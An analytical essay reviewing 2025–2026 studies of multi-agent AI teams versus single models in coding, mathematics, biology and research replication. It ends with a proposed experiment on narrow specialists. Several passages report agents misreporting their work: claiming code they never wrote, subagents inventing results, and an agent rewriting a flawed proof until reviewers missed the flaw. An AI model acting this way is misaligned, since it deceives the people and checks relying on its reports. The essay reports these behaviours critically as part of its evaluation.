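Teams can lose information when they compress their work into messages, but they also do badly when they could easily share everything. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 small puzzles that a single agent can usually solve when it sees all the facts. They gave half the facts to one copy of a model and half to another, and let the two exchange messages. A deterministic program scored each answer from 0 to 1. The "tax" is the difference between two averages:

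tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two agents with half the facts each

The single agent also had a chance to review its answer, so that the pair would not benefit merely from having more turns.

All eleven models lost the most from their solo scores when pairs worked on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid, where one agent might count rows from the top while the other counts from the bottom. They lost less on questions about relationships and least on puzzles with a list of constraints. More capable models generally lost less. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, so they lost at most 0.07, while the weakest models lost about half of their solo score.

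In the failed conversations, agents often stated facts that neither had received, or didn't ask for facts they needed. They also tended not to combine both halves of the facts, and to accept a partner's answer without reworking it. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these habits, and together the instructions recovered about 38% of the loss. Recovery fell to about 10% without the instruction to rework the partner's answer, but only to 36% without the one to combine the facts.

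These results suggest that much of the loss comes from poor conversational habits, which developers may be able to correct through training. The halves were short, and agents often sent theirs in full, so limits on sharing information did not make a loss unavoidable. The puzzles were artificial and involved only two agents, though, so the loss on real projects could be much larger or smaller.

Programming offers a more realistic test. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

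Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which didn't significantly improve their success rate but did reduce conflicting edits, especially when an agent began by sending a plan. In one case, two agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the program failed even though their edits fitted together.

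Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent explained what it was doing, but the other ignored the explanation. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by saying it had added code when it hadn't. The other 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought another feature, we would expect some of this fall, because every feature has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three features would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The observed fall was steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

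The conditions were unusually harsh because neither agent could see the other's code or test the combined program. Human programmers would normally merge their work, find the problem and fix it. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams but didn't test any human teams, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done under the same rules.

Messages were much more useful in a survival game that required good timing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of three agents in a world where they had to explore, trade, build and fight. Some jobs required several agents to act at the same moment, and others required one to finish what another had started. On the hardest setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination points with messages and 5.3% without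 them. Its score on ordinary tasks fell much less.

The 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum score, but the maximum is a poor standard. Three of the researchers played as a team on the hardest setting for up to two hours and reached 22%. Models that were good at the game weren't always good at coordinating. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary tasks but earned only 4.2% of the points for coordination, less than half as much as a much smaller model from Google. A better general model may therefore be worse at working in a team. The game offers many goals, but it is only loosely comparable to research because its designers fixed the goals and the points in advance.

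### Experts, mixtures and copies

In nearly all these experiments, every member of a team was a copy of the same general model, so the results provide very little evidence about narrow specialists. A few experiments came somewhat closer to testing specialists by giving team members different knowledge or abilities.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four agents a classic exercise from research on human groups, in which the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a disaster, such as a crash on the Moon. One agent on each team received an expert's notes on every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the informed agent's own ranking in the Moon exercise, and 56% more in a similar exercise about a fire at sea. Telling the team who the expert was made no clear difference in either exercise.

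The transcripts show that this happened because agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit would be nearly useless because the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent praised the argument, then proposed a compromise that ranked the unit higher. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also protected teams from a member who was trying to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted bad advice as well as good. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and now old.

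Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five collections. In these tests, the best member could change from question to question.

| Questions | Best single model | Team, not told who knew most | Team, told who knew most | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
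| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that weren't told who the expert was fell up to 41.1% short of the ideal in the last column, in which the team always picks the right member. This figure is wrongly described in the paper's summary as the gap between teams and their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. Uninformed teams did about as well as the best single model on four collections and clearly worse on MATH-500. Informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five, although with only 100 questions the smaller differences could be luck.

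This result is more encouraging for specialists than the title suggests. A team can benefit from members who know different things if something identifies the right member for each question. In the experiment, the researchers did this. A team working on an open-ended problem would have to do it itself, which again raises the difficulty of finding a coordinator that understands enough about every field.

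Tessera and colleagues' game also restricts what each agent can do. In the hardest setting, a miner almost always succeeds at mining, while other agents succeed at it only 10% of the time. Like human specialists, these agents have narrow abilities but general understanding. When the researchers built six teams from three different models, all six coordinated worse than teams of copies of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though five did slightly better on ordinary tasks. The mixed teams may have coordinated worse because agents find it easier to anticipate copies of themselves, which has nothing to do with breadth.

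Other experiments with mixed models found no consistent benefit either. In a small trial for *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, pairing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano gave scores between 0.71 and 0.76. These were above the average of the scores for two copies of GPT-5 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, but well below the GPT-5 pair's score.

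All the models in these mixtures were still general. A direct test would use models that had each learned only one field and couldn't follow a discussion about another. They might defer to an expert more readily, since they would have no competing answer, but they also couldn't tell when the expert was wrong.

### Software projects that lasted for weeks

Controlled experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens on a large project. Single agents have had trouble with long work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a long history. The necessary information was still in the context, but the agents lost track of their goal or repeated the same useless steps. Newer models can work for much longer, but this weakness is one reason developers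 tried teams.

Teams can also save time, which the success rates above don't measure. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, n agents can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent. With 16 agents and 90% of the work in parallel, the limit is 6.4 times. On a project that would take one agent several months, that could matter more than a small loss of efficiency.

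In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. "Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes" describes the project, which took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile a working version of the Linux operating system.

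No agent coordinated the others. Each looked for the next obvious problem and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It stopped working when the agents started on Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

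Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the Linux files, while Claude's compiler handled a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. The agents could divide the work again, but only because a person recognised the difficulty and already had a correct compiler to compare against. Carlini also had to add stricter automatic checks, because new features kept breaking old ones.

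A better base model made a large difference. According to Carlini, earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but couldn't compile large, real programs. This suggests the number of agents was not the main limit, though nobody ran a single Opus 4.6 agent with the same budget for comparison.

Cursor, which makes programming software, had a similar experience with hundreds of agents, described in "Scaling Long-Running Autonomous Coding" (2026). Its first teams had no hierarchy. Agents reserved parts of the work in a shared file, but often held their reservations too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents slowed to the output of about two or three. When Cursor removed the reservations, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project.

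*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agent teams with networks of computers, which also suffer from conflicting versions of the same data and from slow members that hold up the rest. Engineers have known how to manage these problems for decades, but agents add a new one when they avoid the hard part of a job.

Cursor then separated planning from doing. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without considering the wider project, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried an agent to check and combine the others' changes, but removed it because it became a bottleneck.

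The browser's quality is hard to judge. Outside programmers who tried the published code soon found that it didn't compile, and Cursor had to repair it. They also pointed out that it relied on existing libraries for some important parts, although Cursor had described it as built from scratch. A million lines of code is evidence that the agents could keep working, but it is a poor measure of how well they worked. The compiler project is more convincing because it had demanding tests written by other people.

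Cursor found that GPT-5.2, a general model, planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming. This is only weak evidence that breadth helps with planning, because GPT-5.2 was also newer, but it fits the pattern in which specialised training helps more with a defined job than with deciding which jobs to do.

### Work without a test suite

In both projects, agents could test their work by running code. Much unstructured work can't be checked this way, and checking can greatly improve results. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which agents plan a trip that must satisfy many requirements at once. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time, although it often met the individual requirements. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding programs that formally checked the plans raised this to as much as 65%. People who run a business or commission a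 design can rarely write down their requirements precisely enough for a program to check them.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product design, animation and architecture. People compared each agent's work with what a paid professional had delivered. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, though that figure is a year old and newer models probably do better. The results show how different this work is from programming with tests, where agents of the same period were already solving a large share of the problems. The test mainly concerned individual agents, so it doesn't show whether teams would have helped. A simple check could have caught the many submissions that were incomplete or contained files that didn't open, but not the complete ones that weren't good enough for a client.

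Profit measures a business's success, though it may take months to show whether a decision was right. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, one agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. This shows that a single general agent can manage a long series of connected decisions without having each one checked. But the simulation covers only one kind of business, and its rules don't change in ways its designers hadn't planned.

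Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. The shop lost money in its first months, partly because the agent kept giving discounts to anyone who asked. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies used newer models, gave the agent better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive. The shop did much better, but the executive seems to have contributed little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell, but refunds, which cost the shop more per item than discounts, tripled.

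The executive was another copy of Claude, with the same tendency to please customers as the shopkeeper it supervised. Anthropic thought the improvement came more from better tools and procedures than from the executive. The procedures made the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. They guarded against some mistakes, as tests do for a programmer, but people first had to notice the mistakes and work out which checks would prevent them.

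## Scientific discovery by systems of many agents

Several teams of AI agents have produced results that passed at least one of the checks scientists use on their own work, such as controlled experiments, proofs and peer review. Their developers offer these results as evidence that coordinated agents can contribute to open-ended science. How strongly such a result supports the case for narrow specialists depends on which models the agents ran on, what people supplied, and how well one model would have done alone.

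### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that turns a scientist's research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. A supervisor agent assigns the work. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third compares them in pairs through simulated debates. Other agents group similar ideas, rewrite the best ones and look for recurring criticisms. In the published study, every agent was a copy of Gemini 2.0 prompted for its role. A 2026 review, *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, notes that such systems use explicit control logic to connect prompted agents.

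The comparisons give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 200-point lead in Elo rating means winning about 76% of the time. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings kept rising as the system used more computation. But an Elo rating measures only how often the judge prefers a hypothesis, and the judge was part of the system. The ratings could have risen partly because the hypotheses became better at winning debates, without becoming more likely to be true.

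Laboratory tests are more convincing. The researchers asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, was active.

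KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a non-cancerous control line required 180 nanomolar for the same effect. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold difference as promising. But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those two lines. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In five, the drugs reinforced one another in one cell line, but only two combinations did so in both lines tested.

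*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reasonably suggests concluding from results like these only that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates that gained laboratory support. The experts' choices may have contributed a lot. To credit the team of agents, researchers would need to put a single Gemini model's suggestions through the same selection and tests.

### A question that already had an answer

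Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know how one type of these elements had spread to so many species. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that the elements use tails from different phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The Imperial group had reached the same answer through experiments but hadn't published it.

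The Imperial group chose the question well. They had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. They knew that the question had an answer and that the answer mattered, which are both hard to know at the start of a project.

The system also had a strong hint. According to a *New Scientist* passage that a reader posted under Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*, the group had published a related paper in 2023. That paper, which Co-Scientist received, described how these elements take tails from phages. At the time, the group thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but it later discovered that they could also use tails floating outside the cell. The system therefore didn't have to come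 up with the idea that the elements take tails, though it still had to recognise that the earlier finding explained the spread between species, much as the participants in the tumour experiment had to recognise that the fortress story applied.

### Was the team better than one model?

Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with single models. Experts in biomedicine ranked its answers to 11 of their own research questions against those of two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1, without knowing which system wrote which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. If the experts ranked all four answers without ties, the overall average had to be 2.5, so the other three systems averaged about 2.55. This is a very small lead, and it is based on only 11 questions.

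In the automatic ratings, Co-Scientist eventually scored well above all the single models, but it also used much more computation. The researchers note that two newer reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using a fraction as much. Removing or changing individual agents affected the results. For example, giving the reviewing agent a search engine prevented it from approving ideas that only seemed new. This is good evidence that hypotheses should be reviewed with access to the literature, but a single agent could do that review as a separate step.

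### Two more systems in biology

The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in 2025, looks more like a team of narrow specialists, though all its agents were copies of GPT-4o. A researcher asked it to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. An agent acting as principal investigator chose an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and a critic joined their meetings.

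The project is a good example of a general model directing narrow tools. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, decided to modify four known nanobodies and designed a procedure that combined a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold, and Rosetta, which estimates how strongly molecules bind. Researchers made 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants. The narrow programs could score millions of possible changes, which GPT-4o couldn't do reliably, but they couldn't have decided to start from existing nanobodies or worked out how to use one another's scores.

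FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, developed Robin, which uses separate agents to search the literature and analyse data. For dry macular degeneration, a disease that damages the retina, Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs and experiments. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data. Its next suggestions included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that had the desired effect on cells in a dish. Robin could revise its plan after seeing a result, which is an important part of open-ended work. But its agents relied on general language models, and people chose the disease and could have caught a badly designed experiment before running it.

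### A workbench for mathematicians

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the role of people is more explicit. A mathematician first discusses the problem with a project coordinator and approves a set of goals. The coordinator gives each goal to one or more workstreams, each with its own coordinator that can call agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents share files, and a workstream can't mark its report as finished until several reviewing agents approve it. All the agents use standard Gemini models without special training.

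The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. A group can describe the symmetries of an object. A *presentation* defines a group by listing some basic operations and the equations they obey. For instance, one operation a with the equation a² = 1 defines a group with two elements, a and 1. Without the equation, a, a², a³ and so on would all be different, and the group would be infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has a presentation in which removing any one equation makes the group infinite.

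The system started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. One coordinator had a program search for presentations in which some equation wasn't essential. The program found two, but these didn't settle the question, because a group can have many presentations. The coordinator stopped there and submitted its report for review. A reviewer noticed a way to prove the original claim, and the coordinator switched to writing up that proof. A reviewer then found a gap in it. When Lackenby read the rejected proof, he admired its strategy and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The answer to the problem turned out to be yes.

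Like the colleague who noticed the scorch marks on the metal sample, this reviewer did much more than it was assigned. A narrow program that could only check proofs might have found the gap, but it would not have suggested a new strategy. Lackenby's contribution was just as important, and he thought the system worked best for people who already knew the area.

Other users also had successes. Semon Rezchikov obtained a useful lemma in his field and said the system saved him about a week of work on an approach that led nowhere. Gergely Bérczi received proofs of two conjectures, which were still under human review when the paper appeared. These are selected cases, though, and Zheng and colleagues say some users found the system less effective.

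The researchers also reported that when an agent couldn't repair a flawed proof, it sometimes kept rewriting the proof until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw. At other times, the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with every round. The researchers added that it is often impossible to plan mathematical research in advance, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. They judged that current models were far behind people at deciding what to do when an unexpected difficulty came up.

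### Forty-eight per cent against nineteen

There is also a much clearer comparison between the co-mathematician and its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. The developers couldn't see the problems or watch the runs. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 19%. The 23 included three that no system Epoch had previously tested had solved.

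The difference is too large to put down to luck, but the two systems didn't have equal resources. Epoch's usual set-up gives a model a Python interpreter and a limited number of tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens. Suppose Gemini had a 19% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed is

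1 − (1 − 0.19)³ = 47%

This exaggerates what repetition could do, because a model is likely to fail again on very hard problems, and something would have to pick out the correct answer. Still, it shows that a moderate increase in computation could account for much of the difference.

Examples that Zheng and colleagues give from another set of problems suggest that the tools also mattered. In one, the co-mathematician turned a question about tilings into a logic problem and wrote a program to solve it, while the single models attempted a much harder theoretical proof. In another, it looked up the exact conditions of a theorem that the single models had applied too loosely. One agent with the same tools, files and time could have done either. The most useful comparison would give a single Gemini agent those resources and let it review its own work from a fresh context.

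| System | Models behind the agents | What people supplied | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Gemini 2.0 | Goal, choice of candidates, experiments | Tests on cells, an unpublished finding |
| Virtual Lab | GPT-4o, with narrow protein tools | Goal, guidance, experiments | Binding tests |
| Robin | General language models | Disease, experiments | Tests on cells |
| AI co-mathematician | Gemini 3.1 | Problem, approval of goals, missing steps | Proof checking by people, known answers |

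### A team that shares its files

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system that allows a better test of one part of a team's design. It takes a written specification, such as a machine-learning paper, and tries to build a working version and reproduce the results. A coordinator calls agents, all using the same model, to read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. Each agent returns a short summary to the coordinator and saves the details, including plans, failed attempts and experimental results, in shared files. The next agent gets a map of the files and opens the ones it needs, which should reduce the information lost in handoffs.

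The researchers tested the system on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 research papers and grades the replications against detailed lists of requirements, and on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions. Each system had one graphics processor and 24 hours per task.

| System | PaperBench score | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7 | 82% |
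| The same team without the shared-file system | 27.3 | 50% |
| Best alternative tested with GLM-5 | 22.6 | 65% |
| AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 82% |
| Best alternative tested with Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 77% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5 | 68% |

AiScientist clearly outperformed the alternatives, and extra spending alone doesn't explain why. With GLM-5, it cost $12.20 per PaperBench task, compared with $4.90 for the best alternative. But another alternative, which ran for many more rounds, cost $54.90 per task and scored slightly lower than the $4.90 one.

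Without the shared files, the team still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. The share of competitions in which it won any medal fell below that of the best alternative. The files seem to have been most useful late in a project, when an agent had to build on what earlier agents had learned. Codex improved faster in the first few hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist kept improving.

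This is strong evidence for keeping complete records, and it supports the worry that summaries lose information that later work needs. It is weaker evidence for using many agents, since one agent could keep the same files and consult them whenever its context filled up. The tasks were also less open-ended than research usually is, because someone else had already chosen the question and, in the replication tasks, the method and the target results.

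### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open-ended task, in which an agent had to choose its own methods. They gave the agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables normally handles.

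The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and the ability to start subagents. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, except for fixing one fault in the surrounding software. The literature reviews impressed the authors, who also found the agent's first hypotheses similar to their own. But they firmly rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

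Most of the problems arose after the agents had formed their first ideas. They tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results looked poor. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although 110 hours remained. It then argued that no such detector could work because its own had failed. One reviewer, David Africa, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

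Criticism didn't solve the problem. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But the reviewers also raised minor objections, and the agents treated them all alike, adding qualifications instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they weren't simply short of resources.

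The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation. The scores were low enough that a slightly more generous grader probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, but two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail.

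### Would more agents have helped?

The agents already gave work to subagents routinely, but rarely used one to start again with a clean context. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a setting that coordinates several agents. This system found a better set of real data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving too little to test its best idea properly, and again failed to make a new contribution.

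A designer could make better use of extra agents by forcing them to explore different approaches, as in Kitcher's example of the chemists. If five teams each had an independent 10% chance of producing a publishable paper, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance would be lower if the teams were copies of one model, because copies tend to share mistakes.

Someone would also have to recognise the good paper. One of the outside AI reviewers in this study recommended accepting early drafts of these poor papers. The agents' own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so it is hard to know whether it could tell good from bad or would have rejected anything. A similar doubt applies to one of the judges checked in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open research problems. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave 86.5% of the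 submissions the same overall grade in all four of its runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra was consistent partly because it didn't pass a single submission on both of the main criteria.

In the Kirgis experiments, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error because it had instructions to check their work. Deciding whether to abandon a whole approach is hard to delegate, because it depends on what the project has already tried, how good those tests were and what else might work. An agent that saw only one experiment couldn't make that decision well, and a specialist in running experiments might not know about the other approaches.

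Choosing a research question also seems to be difficult for agents. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and two other AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. The reviewers' average scores, out of 5, were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Human experts might have scored the papers differently, but these results resemble those of the Kirgis study, where the agents carried out the work competently and had trouble making it worthwhile.

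A better model may help more than a larger team. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) compared three OpenAI models working on research projects through Codex. Averaged over two rounds of grading, scores for handling the literature rose from 71 for GPT-5.5 to 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90 for GPT-6 Astra, and scores for claims rose from 49 to 53 to 61. Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work, but this concern doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5.

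### How long does a team's lead last?

Progress on the FrontierMath benchmark has repeatedly surprised its makers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems, reports that AI systems solved about 2% of the problems when the benchmark launched in late 2024. People involved expected it to stay difficult for years, but within months the scores were between 10% and 25%. In May 2025, Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write the harder Tier 4 problems, each meant to be worth a professional's time.

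The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. The co-mathematician set a new high of 48% in May 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's report "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it had become too easy to show which of the best systems was better.

These last two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June Epoch had replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43. The change was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The co-mathematician could have lost credit for a correct solution because of an error in the original answer key. Even so, the corrections are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so a new model seems to have overtaken the best team in about four months. Nobody can tell from this set whether a team built on Astra would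 do better still, because hardly any problems remain unsolved.

We also can no longer tell from a model's name how many agents did the work. For example, the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol coordinates several agents but looks to the user like a single model. If Astra used a setting like this on FrontierMath, its score would be a result for a team of copies of a general model. If it worked as one agent in Epoch's usual set-up, the score would show that a single general agent can now do what recently took a team. Either way, the score would not be a success for narrow specialists.

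The lead doesn't always disappear so quickly. AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap and fairly small model, slightly outscored Codex with the much stronger GPT-5.5 on PaperBench, at about half the cost. A team of agents may keep its advantage longer on work that needs many rounds of experiments and careful records than on problems a better model can solve by reasoning.

AI work in mathematics has since moved beyond set problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", the manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special family of shapes. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain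 errors.

If most of the results hold up, they will be much better evidence of open-ended ability than a score on set problems. A Lean check establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether it is interesting. We can't tell from the number of manuscripts how many problems the model attempted, who chose them, or whether several copies worked together. We would need to know all three to use the manuscripts as evidence for or against coordination.

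### The missing experiment

None of these systems is a team of narrow specialists. *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks like one because its coordinator sends each problem to a mathematics, physics, chemistry or general worker. But the workers, as described, differ in their roles and procedures, not in what a model has learned. The system reached the level of human gold medallists in five mathematics and physics competitions, though Olympiad problems have known solutions and usually belong to one obvious field.

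A direct test would give the same open-ended research questions to a general model and to components that really are narrow, with equal computation. It would need four systems:

| System | Workers | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One general model, working alone | None |
| Copies | Several copies of the general model | The same general model |
| Mixed | Narrow specialists | The general model |
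| Narrow | Narrow specialists | A model trained only to coordinate |

Comparing Single with Copies would show the effect of dividing the work. Comparing Copies with Mixed would show the effect of narrowing the workers, and comparing Mixed with Narrow would show the effect of narrowing the coordinator. Most existing experiments compare only Single with Copies.

For research on cracked metal parts, the specialists might cover metallurgy, chemistry, mechanics and statistics. Together, the four specialists and the narrow coordinator would get as much training computation as the general model. All of them would need enough ordinary language to exchange messages. Before the experiment, the researchers would test every specialist outside its field, because one that did well there wouldn't be narrow. They would also test it within its field, since a badly trained specialist would make the comparison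 unfair. Mixed would use more training computation than the others, so it would help show where a difference comes from but would not be a fair competitor.

All four systems would then get the same budget for each project, covering messages, failed attempts and checks as well as useful work. The researchers should repeat the test with several budgets, because the best system might change with the budget. The questions could come from unpublished research, as in the Kirgis study, but the graders shouldn't know which system wrote which paper. As in the audit of a system of specialists, some questions should force a change of plan, and nobody should adjust a system during a run.

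Two questions would be far too few. If experts would accept half of the general model's papers and a fifth of the narrow team's, the researchers would need about 39 papers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At $3,000 of model use per paper, running the four systems would cost $468,000, not counting training or grading.

Training would probably cost much more. If the models were small, all four systems might fail every question, and the experiment would show nothing. The general model would have to be good enough to do some real research, which may mean training it at close to the scale of the best commercial models, and then spending as much again on the specialists. A cheaper version would make each specialist by removing most of an existing general model's knowledge outside one field. This could show whether narrow components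 can do the work together, but not whether anyone could have made them without first building a general model.
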